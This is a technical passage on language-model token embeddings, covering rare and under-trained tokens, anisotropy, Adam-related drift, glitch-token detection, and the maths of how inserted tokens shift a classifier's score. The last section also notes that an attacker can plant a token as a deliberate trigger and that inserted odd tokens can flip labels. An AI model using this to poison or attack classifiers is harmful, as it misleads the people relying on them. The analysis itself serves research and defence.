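|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropy | Normal | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.293 |
| Isotropy | Rare tokens frozen | 0.840 | 0.651 | 0.831 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | Normal | 16.58 | 224.24 | 813.76 | 20.77 |
| Perplexity | Rare tokens frozen | 16.48 | 233.92 | 3,017.53 | 20.78 |

The rare group's isotropy of 0.831 means little, since random vectors that never move stay evenly spread. The important result is that the isotropy of frequent tokens doubled, although nobody had changed how they were trained. This is good evidence that the rare tokens had been narrowing the space for the others. But the model barely improved at predicting frequent tokens, so the narrow cone had done them little harm by this measure. It became far worse at predicting rare tokens, as expected when it can't learn their embeddings.

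In further runs, Yu and colleagues froze the rare tokens' embeddings only until a chosen step. Whenever they started training these embeddings, the embeddings' isotropy fell steeply. The isotropy of the frequent tokens' embeddings then fell too, and the two groups became more similar to each other.

Freezing a row blocks useful and harmful updates alike. To separate them, Yu and colleagues split the gradient of a rare token into three parts:

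- a pull toward contexts in which that token is correct
- a push away from contexts in which a more common token is correct
- a push away from contexts in which another rare token is correct

They kept the pull in every run and switched off one or both of the pushes. Switching off only the push from other rare tokens' contexts left the overall isotropy at 0.317, hardly better than the 0.293 of normal training. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with the push from common tokens' contexts switched on as with it off. This identifies the harmful part as the accumulated pᵥh from contexts where a common token was the right answer.

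Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens the push from common tokens' contexts instead of removing it. The program calculates each token's average number of occurrences per step over the last pass through the data. If that average is below a cut-off (they tried 0.01 to 0.05), the program multiplies the push by the average. A token averaging 0.002 occurrences per step would therefore receive only 0.2% of the push. A milder gate reduces the push that the rarest tokens receive from the contexts of other rare tokens.

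Yu and colleagues also tested gating on a larger, 24-layer model with the GPT-2 Medium architecture, trained from scratch on the same text. With gating, isotropy rose from 0.377 to 0.813, and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75. Perplexity on frequent tokens barely changed (13.30 without gating, 13.35 with it), and overall perplexity stayed at 15.51 because rare tokens fill so few positions in a text. The model also predicted 345 different rare tokens, up from 91, compared with 300 in the human-written text. Without the main gate, isotropy was 0.367, no better than with normal training.

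Gating also brought the embeddings closer to human judgements of word similarity. The rank correlation rose from 35 to 65 out of 100 on the RG65 test, but only from 32 to 36 on a test of rare words. Gating stops a vector from drifting by weakening a harmful push, but it can't supply the examples a model needs to learn what a rare word means.

The experiments used tied models trained on a corpus that is small by present standards, and a fifth of the vocabulary counted as rare. Many of those tokens would have occurred in the training text, unlike " TheNitrome" in OpenWebText. There is therefore strong evidence that rare tokens can narrow the whole embedding matrix in this type of model, but the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

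### The optimiser's part in the drift

In the gradient formula, the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients of all the output rows sum to zero, as the movements of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 did in the worked step. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that under SGD the average output embedding therefore never moves. The push on rare tokens alone can't move the whole vocabulary in one direction, because the other rows move the opposite way by the same total amount.

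Developers usually train language models with the optimiser Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so weights with tiny gradients take steps of nearly the same size as weights with large ones. On the first step, this ratio is +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient. In the three-token example, A would move by +0.3 and B and C by −0.3, which shifts the average by −0.1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 49,999 rows would take a full-sized step away from h.

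Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, over a whole training run, Adam's running average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam therefore divides rare tokens' updates by much smaller numbers, which makes those updates larger. This may also explain why the rare and frequent embeddings in Yu and colleagues' runs became more similar. A shift shared by all the embeddings would have that effect, whereas two groups moving in opposite directions would become less alike.

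To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with Coupled Adam, which differs from Adam only in averaging the squared-gradient estimates over the vocabulary, so every token gets the same effective learning rate. The table shows the smallest and largest of their models, trained on 20 billion and 210 billion tokens. The shift is the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings.

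| Model | Optimiser | Isotropy | Shift | Word similarity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | Adam | 0.10 | 0.82 | 5 | 3.03 |
| 125 million parameters | Coupled Adam | 0.83 | 0.03 | 57 | 2.97 |
| 2.6 billion parameters | Adam | 0.34 | 0.41 | 54 | 2.131 |
| 2.6 billion parameters | Coupled Adam | 0.65 | 0.14 | 67 | 2.129 |

The runs differed only in how they treated the embeddings, so this is direct evidence that Adam causes much of the common shift. The isotropy measure depends heavily on how far the average embedding lies from the origin, so the first two columns of results largely measure the same improvement. Coupled Adam barely improved prediction in the larger model, and on a quarter of the data it did slightly worse (a loss of 2.273 against 2.257).

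The optimiser also affected which tokens had long vectors. In the smaller model, the correlation between a token's frequency and its vector's length was −0.66 with Adam and +0.77 with Coupled Adam. A few extremely common tokens have a large influence on such a correlation, so it is weak evidence about the rarest ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that rare tokens always have short vectors.

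Some shift remained in the largest model even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied embeddings cause it, because the zero-sum rule applies only to the output gradients. They did not test this, but they cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer that found better isotropy in the Pythia models, whose embeddings are untied.

Kar extended the analysis to other optimisers in a preprint from September 2026. SGD with momentum and the newer optimisers Shampoo and Muon preserve the average output embedding, but Adam, Adafactor and Lion do not. In an untied model without weight decay, a shift common to all output rows has no effect on predictions because it changes all the scores by the same amount. With tied embeddings it does affect predictions, because it also moves the input rows.

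Kar also describes an effect that changes predictions and that removing the common shift would not undo. When a rare token occurs, its large gradient immediately raises the running average of squared gradients, which makes the upward step smaller. The average then decays until the token occurs again, so the small downward steps grow. Sign descent, an extreme relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient. Under sign descent, the score of a token that occurs in every tenth training step goes up once and down nine times by the same amount. This is a net fall of eight steps per cycle, however improbable the token already is, and the score of a token that never occurs falls at every training step.

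Adam is less extreme. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, Kar derived the probability at which a rare token settles if it occurs at regular intervals. As a share of the token's true frequency, it approaches

κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the average number of steps between occurrences divided by the memory of the running average, also in steps. A token that occurs once per memory length (κ = 1) settles at 77% of its frequency. At κ = 10, it settles at about 3%. Reducing the learning rate doesn't help, since it scales the upward and downward steps alike.

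Kar checked the theory on a small language model with an artificial vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred. When Adam had a memory of 20 steps, the model assigned rare tokens probabilities that averaged about 7% of their true frequency. With a memory of 1,000 steps, the average was about 94%. The unused tokens were roughly a million times less probable under the short-memory version of Adam than under SGD. Weight decay reduced the shared shift in the scores by about two-thirds but did not stop it.

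These tests are all small and synthetic, and Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large models. With a batch of four million tokens and a memory of 20 steps, κ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. Few tokens are that rare, but they include the barely trained ones.

### Anisotropy without a subword vocabulary

Anisotropy also appears in models without a large vocabulary of word pieces, which should be nearly free of it if rare tokens were its only cause. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen hidden states in several such models, including ByT5, which reads and writes single bytes, and CANINE, which reads characters. Every model had clearly anisotropic hidden states in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction seemed to be more anisotropic than the rest.

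The character-based models are an imperfect control. CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE read characters but still predict words or word pieces, so the vectors for rare items in their output layers could drift. Even a byte vocabulary has a few unused values, such as 0xF5.

The results for speech models are harder to dismiss. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from audio, and their average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. All but two of the image transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, while most of the image models built on convolutions (filters that scan an image) were not. Something about the transformer itself therefore seems to contribute to anisotropy.

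Godey and colleagues suggest that self-attention is the cause. For each position in a text, attention computes a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information flows between them. Attention can concentrate on a few positions only if some dot products are large. In training checkpoints of BERT, the average query and the average key increasingly pointed in the same or opposite directions as attention became more concentrated. Even an untrained transformer layer produced outputs slightly more similar to each other than its inputs were.

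This account is also incomplete. Godey and colleagues say their results are correlational and don't prove that concentrated attention requires anisotropy. In some of the models they tested, including HuBERT, the degree of anisotropy was not significantly correlated with a common shift of the hidden states, so anisotropy may have more than one form.

The two accounts mostly concern different vectors, so they conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yu and colleagues measured rows of the embedding matrix, and Godey and colleagues measured hidden states. Self-attention can explain why hidden states resemble each other even in models that process sound, but not why the embedding rows for rare tokens separate from those for common ones, or why freezing a fifth of the rows doubled the isotropy of the rows for frequent tokens. For a text classifier, the drift of the rare tokens' rows matters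 most, and it would still matter if rare tokens turned out not to affect the rest of the space.

The two mechanisms may also reinforce each other. An unseen token's output row drifts steadily only if the hidden states share a direction, and self-attention may help give them one. Neither paper tests this link. One could test it directly by training the same model twice, once with standard attention and once with attention that keeps the hidden states evenly spread, and comparing how far the output rows of unseen tokens move.

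## What it means for a token to be an outlier, and how it is measured

Published reports place odd tokens in three different parts of the embedding space: close to its centre, far from the origin, and almost exactly on the origin. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures and often different matrices. An outlier token is one whose embedding e is atypical on a stated measure. Four measures are common:

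- length: ‖e‖, the distance from the origin
- direction: the cosine similarity between e and a reference vector
- distance from the mean: ‖e − μ‖, where μ, the centroid, is the average of all the embeddings
- neighbourhood: which tokens lie nearest to e, and how densely

### Extreme on one measure, ordinary on another

Suppose a vocabulary has two-dimensional embeddings, and its ordinary tokens are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around (4, 0). It also has four odd tokens, A to D, which are too few to move the mean noticeably from (4, 0).

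| Token | Vector | Length | Cosine with the mean | Distance from the mean | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On the circle | 3 to 5 | 0.97 to 1 | 1 | Related words |
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 | All ordinary tokens, equally far away |
| B | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | Empty |
| C | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 5.7 | Empty |
| D | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 0.97 | 1 | Other word fragments |

A search for unusual lengths would find only B, and a search for unusual directions would find only C. Measuring distance from the mean would find A, B and C, with A unusual because it is too close. D can be detected only by examining its neighbours.

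Token A is also closer to most tokens than they are to each other, a property that matters more in real embedding spaces, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In those spaces, two ordinary tokens that lie in unrelated directions from the centre, each at distance 1, are about 1.41 apart, while A is only 1 away from both. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed this pattern when they listed the nearest neighbours of various tokens and found the same anomalous ones on almost every list. A commenter told them the effect is called hubness, and it probably explains why strange strings kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups.

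### Near the centre in two models, far from it in a third

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the anomalous tokens were closest to the centroid of all the token embeddings. This was right for GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but in GPT-2 XL the anomalous tokens tended to be the farthest from it.

| Model | Average distance from the centroid | Distance of typical anomalous tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
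| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 to 1.54 | " TheNitrome", 1.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.32 to 3.34 | " TheNitrome", 3.32 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | " SolidGoldMagikarp", 0.06 |

The tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 XL are some of the most common in English, such as " It", " That" and "'re". " TheNitrome" is an outlier in both GPT-2 models, but it is unusually close to the centroid in the smaller model and unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. A search limited to tokens near the centroid would have missed it in GPT-2 XL.

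In both GPT-2 models, the anomalous tokens' distances from the centroid fall within a very narrow range, as one would expect if training had pushed all the unseen tokens to nearly the same place. The spread of the ordinary tokens would then determine whether that place is closer to the centroid than most tokens are. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest instead that the models may have started from different random embeddings, but they had no training checkpoints to test this.

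A commenter on the 2023 post objected that the clustering reflected GPT-2's tied embeddings. In a tied matrix, the row of an unseen token shows only how the model avoids predicting it. The commenter expected the pattern not to appear in GPT-3, whose embeddings they believed were untied.

GPT-J is a good test of this objection because it uses GPT-2's tokeniser but has untied embeddings. Its anomalous tokens lie even closer to the centroid than GPT-2's, so the effect does not require tied embeddings, though they may still explain it in GPT-2. In GPT-J, the tokens are probably near the centroid because their input vectors are very short. A vector close to zero is also close to the mean if the mean lies near the origin. Land and Bartolo searched GPT-J for short input vectors and confirmed " attRot" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained, and both are on the list of tokens nearest the centroid.

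### Can a token be impossible to predict?

The centroid finding led another reader to conjecture that the "unspeakable" tokens lie inside the convex hull of the other embeddings. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

If the conjecture holds for a token's output embedding u₀, the token can never be the model's top prediction. Write u₀ as a weighted average of other output embeddings:

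u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

For any hidden state h, the raw score of the token is then

u₀·h = a₁(u₁·h) + … + aₙ(uₙ·h)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other token always scores as high or higher. In the invented vocabulary, A is the average of the other two tokens, which are at (4, 1) and (4, −1). For h = (x, y), A scores 4x, while the other two score 4x + y and 4x − y, so one of them scores higher than A unless y is zero. A program that samples at random from the model's probabilities could still pick A.

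The reader tested the idea on GPT-J's embeddings by drawing 3 million random directions and recording which token scored highest in each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins had called "truly weird". When the reader replaced the embeddings with random vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

This is good evidence that many of the anomalous tokens lie deep inside the cloud, but the other 48 came first at least once, so they can't be inside the hull. Most of the single letters, digits and punctuation marks at the start of the vocabulary also never came first, though they are common. If the reader used the input matrix, the proof does not apply to GPT-J's predictions, because GPT-J predicts with a separate output matrix and adds a constant for each token.

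The conjecture fails as a general explanation because in GPT-2 XL, the token farthest from the centroid is "rawdownload", an anomalous token. The farthest point is always a corner of the hull, so some direction of h would make "rawdownload" the top prediction, though the model may never produce such an h.

### Short in one matrix, long in another

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens in GPT-2 tend to have longer output vectors. The paper estimates a token's general probability from the model's weights, not from corpus counts. Lopardo and colleagues used corpus counts for OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. Vector length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, in both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix.

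A curve of this shape can explain both kinds of report, because vectors get longer as frequency falls among common tokens but shorter as it falls among rare ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the curve comes from one small model early in training. The choice of optimiser can also reverse the correlation between frequency and length.

The pattern is simpler in the input matrices of current models. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of the vectors in four of these matrices. Their sample of untrained vectors consisted of rows that developers add to bring the matrix to a convenient size or reserve for later use.

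| Model | Median length, untrained rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

Untrained vectors are clearly shorter than ordinary ones in all four models, but no single length cut-off would work for every model. They are between a fifth and a quarter of the ordinary length in the two Qwen models, and about a hundredth in MiniMax.

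Single-byte tokens can be used to check whether vector length identifies untrained tokens, because valid UTF-8 text never contains 13 of the byte values (0xC0, 0xC1 and 0xF5 to 0xFF). In all four models, the tokens for these 13 bytes were the only ones above the ASCII range whose vectors still had the length of an untrained row. Three other bytes, 0xF1 to 0xF3, never occurred in the researchers' 540 MB sample of public text, yet their vectors were as long as those of well-trained tokens. Those bytes must have appeared in the models' much larger training data. A count of zero in a sample is therefore weaker evidence of under-training than a short vector.

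The length of a token's vector works less well as a measure of how common the token is. Zhang and colleagues found that length rises with frequency up to a point, which differs between models, and then falls. For Qwen3.8-27B, frequencies estimated from the vector lengths of the byte tokens were within a factor of four of estimates from public text.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 collections of open model weights for input vectors with a length below 0.000001 whose tokens real text can produce. They found such vectors in 67 of the 190 models with untied embeddings and in none of the 101 with tied embeddings. The affected tokens include Telugu and Basque word pieces in Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Cyrillic script in Falcon-H1, so some are ordinary text to people who write those languages.

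Weight decay explains these lengths well. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data, 250 of the 251 near-zero vectors had almost the same length, between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. This matches the length the decay formula gives for a row that never received a gradient during training. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had a vector length of at least 0.11.

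Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors and found that 92% had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the median. In an untied model, a token's length can therefore be unusual in the input matrix but not in the output matrix. Only the input vector enters a text encoder.

### Two indicators and their test on OLMo

Land and Bartolo turned these observations into indicators that rank the tokens in a vocabulary by how likely they are to be under-trained. For untied models, they use the length of the input embedding, ‖eᵥ‖, where a low value suggests under-training. This measure requires no examples of untrained tokens.

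For tied models they use direction. Since unseen tokens drift the same way, the average of a few known cases shows where to look. If R is a set of tokens that are certainly or almost certainly untrained, such as reserved entries, their mean output vector is

r = (1/|R|) Σ uᵢ, summed over the tokens i in R

The indicator for a token v is its cosine distance from that mean:

C(v) = 1 − (uᵥ·r) / (‖uᵥ‖ ‖r‖)

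A value near 0 means that the token's embedding vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the untrained tokens, regardless of the vector's length. Land and Bartolo think this shared direction lets the model give a very low score to every token that is never the correct next token.

The two indicators can disagree for good reason. For example, a marker that developers put at the start of every text is common as an input but is never the correct prediction, so its output vector can look untrained while its input vector has a normal length.

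The length of a token's input vector also depends on how developers apply weight decay. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so input vector length couldn't indicate under-training and the output vectors had to be used instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the vectors of tokens in the current batch. Their untrained vectors are short but not near zero, and Land and Bartolo found that a short length still predicted under-training.

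In OLMo v1.7, which was trained with weight decay on its embeddings, all the indicators correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in the first pass through the training data, across ten orders of magnitude.

The length of a token's input embedding also predicted whether the token would fail the repetition test. In the full check of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked as most suspicious. The failure rate was 17.6% in the top 2% of the ranking and 0.03% in the rest.

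An unusual vector makes failure far more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Four out of five of the top candidates passed the repetition test, partly because it was deliberately lenient. The check against real counts covers one untied model, so it is weaker evidence for tied models, such as BERT-based encoders.

The choice between reasonable indicators hardly matters for OLMo, where length, cosine distance and straight-line distance from r each led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens. It matters more for Mistral 7B, where cosine distance led to 63 and input length led to 53.

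### Outliers in a crowd

Many under-trained tokens are not outliers in the sense used by many statistical methods, which define an outlier as an isolated point with few others nearby. The 19 GPT-J tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list are atypical of the vocabulary because they all lie within 0.064 of the centroid, while an average token is 1.00 away. But any two of them are therefore at most 0.13 apart, so they are not isolated.

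*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GlitchHunter, a detector based on this crowding. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into dense groups. It then tests 5% of each group on the model, keeps the groups in which a tested token fails, and repeats the process on the smaller vocabulary until nothing changes. Across eight models, it found 63% of the tokens that fail at least one of three tasks (repetition, spelling and counting characters). Over 99% of the tokens it reported were real failures, but this precision is weak evidence about geometry because the method also tests tokens on the model.

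The missing 37% matter for the claim that glitch tokens cluster. Some may lie alone among ordinary tokens, and others may belong to groups with so few glitch tokens that a 5% sample missed them. Failures at spelling or counting may also be unrelated to under-training, in which case there is no reason to expect the tokens involved to cluster.

A simpler method divided the vocabulary into 50 clusters and selected the one nearest the centre. In GPT-2 small, 22% of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, compared with 0.5% in a random sample. In GPT-2 XL, the figure for the central cluster was 24%, which seems to conflict with Rumbelow and Watkins's finding that that model's anomalous tokens lie far from the centroid. The two studies used different lists of tokens and may have measured from different centres.

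In most models, Land and Bartolo also found a clear second peak near zero in the distribution of indicator values, apart from the main peak of ordinary tokens, which suggests a separate group. This can be consistent with OLMo's smooth relation between indicator and count, because tokens that never occur end up in almost the same place and form the peak, while tokens with a few occurrences fill the gap between them and the rest.

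Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found a similar cluster of scores using a different measure for output vectors. Each token's score is the sum of the absolute sizes of its components along the main directions of the output matrix. This is effectively another measure of length, although Miyashita describes low-scoring tokens as pointing in unimportant directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many tokens shared almost the same minimum score, including Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". In GPT-OSS-120B, strings from Chinese lottery spam scored close to the reserved entries. Miyashita did not check the scores against labelled glitch tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest scores went mostly to single ASCII characters and control characters.

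Tokens that form a separate cluster aren't always under-trained. Rakuten 7B's developers added Japanese tokens to an existing vocabulary and trained the model further. The added tokens form their own cluster in Land and Bartolo's plots, but only a few of them are under-trained fragments.

Judging whether a token's neighbourhood is odd also requires knowing what an ordinary one looks like. *Kronecker Embeddings* examined the nearest neighbours of common words in six models and found that in DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens closest to "run" were all spellings of "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, rather than related words such as "running" or "runner". A word fragment surrounded by usernames and control characters is therefore odd in a way that a common word surrounded by its own variants is not.

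*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) examines the shape of a token's neighbourhood rather than which tokens are in it. If the neighbouring tokens lay on a smooth surface with d dimensions (a manifold), the number of tokens within a radius r would grow in proportion to r^d. Plotting that number against r on logarithmic axes would then give a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope counts as evidence against a smooth surface. A looser model, the fibre bundle, allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise.

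For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53. If it stayed constant, enlarging the radius by 23% would raise the count from one token to the entire vocabulary, so small changes in distance can completely change a list of neighbours. Another token in the paper fails the smooth-surface test but not the looser one. The tests don't use how often tokens occur, so an irregular neighbourhood does not by itself show that a token is rare.

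### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate with unusually large values across most of the vocabulary. It is a column of the embedding matrix, whereas an outlier token is a row. The two are easy to confuse because a large coordinate distorts the measures used to find outlier tokens.

For example, the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If both gain a third coordinate of 10, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their similarity rises to 0.99. The distance between them stays at 1.41. Neither token has become more or less unusual, but their directions are now almost identical. Subtracting the mean removes the shared coordinate and restores the difference in direction.

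A matrix can also have a dominant direction that mixes many coordinates. Miyashita measured how strongly the output matrices of three models extend along their main directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the value was 410 for the strongest direction and 107 for the next. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the values were 135 and 23. The two values were closer in GPT-OSS-120B, at 22 and 11.

The length of the mean vector is a less reliable sign of a shared direction than average cosine similarity, because it also depends on how long the token vectors are. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the other models because its mean input vector has a length of 22, compared with 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. But the average cosine similarity between its tokens is 0.05, lower than Llama's 0.13. If all the token vectors in each model had the same length, the mean vector would be 22%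 of that length in GPT-OSS (√0.05) and 36% in Llama (√0.13). Most of the 60-fold difference therefore probably comes from GPT-OSS having longer token vectors.

Land and Bartolo checked whether shared directions distort their indicators, since the rows of Gemma's tied matrix are all very similar. For Gemma 2B, subtracting the mean raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the strongest direction of variation lowered it to 2,889. For GPT-2 Medium, the number stayed at 49 with either correction. Neither correction helped consistently across the seven models, so they kept the simpler formula.

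## How an inserted token can change a classifier's score

An inserted token can change a classifier's score in two ways. Its vector can move the text embedding to a region where the classifier gives a different score, an effect that depends mostly on the encoder. The token may also have occurred more often in one class of the classifier's labelled examples by chance, so the classifier learned to count it as evidence for that class. This second effect depends mostly on the labelled data. An attacker can also create such a correlation on purpose, which makes the token a trigger.

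### How far the average moves

The simplest encoder averages fixed token vectors and does nothing else. Suppose a text has n tokens with mean z, and someone inserts k copies of a token with vector v. The vectors now add up to nz + kv, so the new mean is

z′ = (nz + kv) / (n + k) = z + k/(n + k) · (v − z)

A linear score s = w·z + b therefore changes by

Δs = k/(n + k) · w·(v − z)

The fraction k/(n + k) is the inserted tokens' share of the new text. The displacement v − z runs from the old mean to the inserted token's embedding, and its dot product with w keeps only the part that affects the classifier's score.

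In an invented example, a text of 12 tokens has z = (0.6, 0.2), and a classifier has w = (5, 0) and b = −1.5. The score is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. Four inserted copies of a token make up a quarter of the new text.

| Inserted vector | Distance from z | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.2) | 1.6 | −2.0 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.14 | −0.125 | 0.80 |
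| (0.6, −3) | 3.2 | 0 | 0.82 |

The token at (0.6, −3) is the farthest from z but has no effect on the score, because its displacement is perpendicular to w. Being an outlier is therefore not enough to change a score. It isn't necessary either, since a well-trained word such as "excellent" should change a sentiment classifier's score a lot.

With this encoder, the score of a text is also the average of the scores that its tokens would get on their own. The original 12 tokens average 1.5, and the token at (−1, 0.2) scores −6.5. Adding three copies of that token is enough to bring the total below zero and change the label at a probability threshold of 0.5. The ordinary token at (0.5, 0.3) scores 1.0 on its own, so no number of copies could change the label. The same insertion affects a longer text less. In a text of 120 tokens with the same mean, four copies of (−1, 0.2) would lower the probability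 only to 0.78.

If z is rescaled to length 1, inserted tokens can change the score even when they move z at a right angle to w. Four copies of (0.6, −3) move z to (0.6, −0.6). After rescaling, the first coordinate falls from 0.95 to 0.71 because the second now makes up more of the fixed length. With the same w and b, the probability drops from 0.96 to 0.88.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes a chance alignment with w less likely. In 768 dimensions, the size of the smaller BERT model, a displacement in a random direction typically has about 1/28 of its length along w (one divided by the square root of 768). But the rows of under-trained tokens in tied models tend to share a direction. If the encoder preserves that direction and w has a component along it, many of these tokens will shift the score the same way.

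### What a transformer changes

In a transformer, the inserted token also changes the hidden states of the tokens around it. Let v̄ be the average final hidden state of the inserted copies and m the average shift in the final hidden states of the original n tokens. Under mean pooling, the change in score is then exactly

Δs = k/(n + k) · w·(v̄ − z) + n/(n + k) · w·m

An odd token can change the score even when the encoder gives it an ordinary hidden state, because inserting it can also shift the hidden states of the other tokens. Suppose the layers turn the odd token at (−1, 0.2) into an ordinary hidden state at (0.5, 0.3), but the 12 original hidden states shift by an average of (−0.3, 0). The four copies now contribute only −0.125 directly, while the shift in the other tokens contributes −1.125, and the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.56.

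Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which removes most differences in length between vectors. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks it down into simple geometric steps. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then rescales the result to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Learned weights then stretch and shift each dimension. Before that last step, (3, 1, 2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.02) both become (1.22, −1.22, 0). A token that stands out only because its vector is short could therefore look ordinary after the first normalisation, whereas one with an unusual direction would still stand out.

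This rule has exceptions. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the near-zero vectors that Liu and colleagues found would stay short. BERT adds a vector for the token's position in the text before it normalises, so if the token vector is very short, the hidden state mostly encodes position.

Differences in vector length can also return in later layers. BERT and RoBERTa keep the length of the running hidden state bounded by normalising it after each block. Many newer models normalise only the copy that enters each block, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance and similarity-aware entropy* (2026) points out that the length of the running hidden state then has no upper limit. When Gupta and colleagues passed a million Wikipedia tokens through seven text-generating models, the lengths grew and varied widely, and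 normalisation cut their spread by a factor of 10 to 100.

If an encoder normalises once more before pooling, all hidden states have roughly the same length R. Neither v̄ nor z can then be much longer than R, so they are at most about 2R apart. Adding one token to a 19-token text can therefore move z directly by at most about a tenth of R. This limit doesn't include changes the insertion causes in the other tokens' hidden states.

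Attention determines how large that shift is. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured a token's contribution to other positions as its attention weight times the length of its transformed vector, which is the vector that attention passes on. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a transformed length of 0.4 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a length of 3 contributes 0.3. BERT gives large weights to full stops, commas and its special separator token, but their transformed vectors are so short that they contribute little.

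For words in general, Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequency rank (where 1 is the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector and 0.06 with the attention weight. BERT therefore amplifies rarer words more through their vectors than through attention weights. The study used 992 Wikipedia extracts, which probably contain few barely trained tokens, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for them.

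Training on sentence pairs appears to strengthen the amplification. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much each word contributed to a sentence's embedding and compared this with the word's information gain, a measure of how much the word reveals about the rest of the sentence, which tends to be higher for rare words. In BERT, with the first token's embedding representing the sentence, information gain explained none of the variation in word contributions. After further training with SimCSE, it explained 32%. In Sentence-BERT, which averages hidden states, the explained share barely changed (from 24% to 23%), but a word's contribution rose twice as steeply with its information gain.

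These encoders learned from examples which words are informative. They had no examples of a token that never occurred in training, so they might treat it as informative, like a rare technical term, or as uninformative, like punctuation.

Attention also pulls the hidden states of a text together, which counteracts the odd token's effect. In both BERT and GTE, a text encoder built on it, Hara and colleagues found that in every layer the output of attention was less spread out than its input. By the last layer of GTE, little of the spread from the incoming hidden states remained. This should bring v̄ closer to z, but the same mixing can also carry part of the odd token into its neighbours.

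In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) traced small token changes through a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. They replaced a token with the one whose embedding was most similar and found that replacing rarer words shifted the input embeddings more. This mostly means that a rare token's closest neighbour tends to be farther away.

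For their second result, Conti and colleagues took the five replacements in each of 500 reviews that changed the input least. Most of these replaced punctuation marks or numbers. The difference between the original and the edited text grew from layer to layer and shrank only in the last one, so a small change doesn't automatically fade as it passes through the layers. The study tested replaced tokens, not inserted ones. It also didn't record the classifier's output, so it doesn't show whether the scores changed.

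A token's row in the embedding matrix isn't enough to predict how inserting the token will change a classifier's score. Researchers have to insert it and measure the effect, as Chen and colleagues did for sticky tokens, which harmed results more than ordinary tokens did when added at 10% of a text's length.

### Words that lean toward one class by chance

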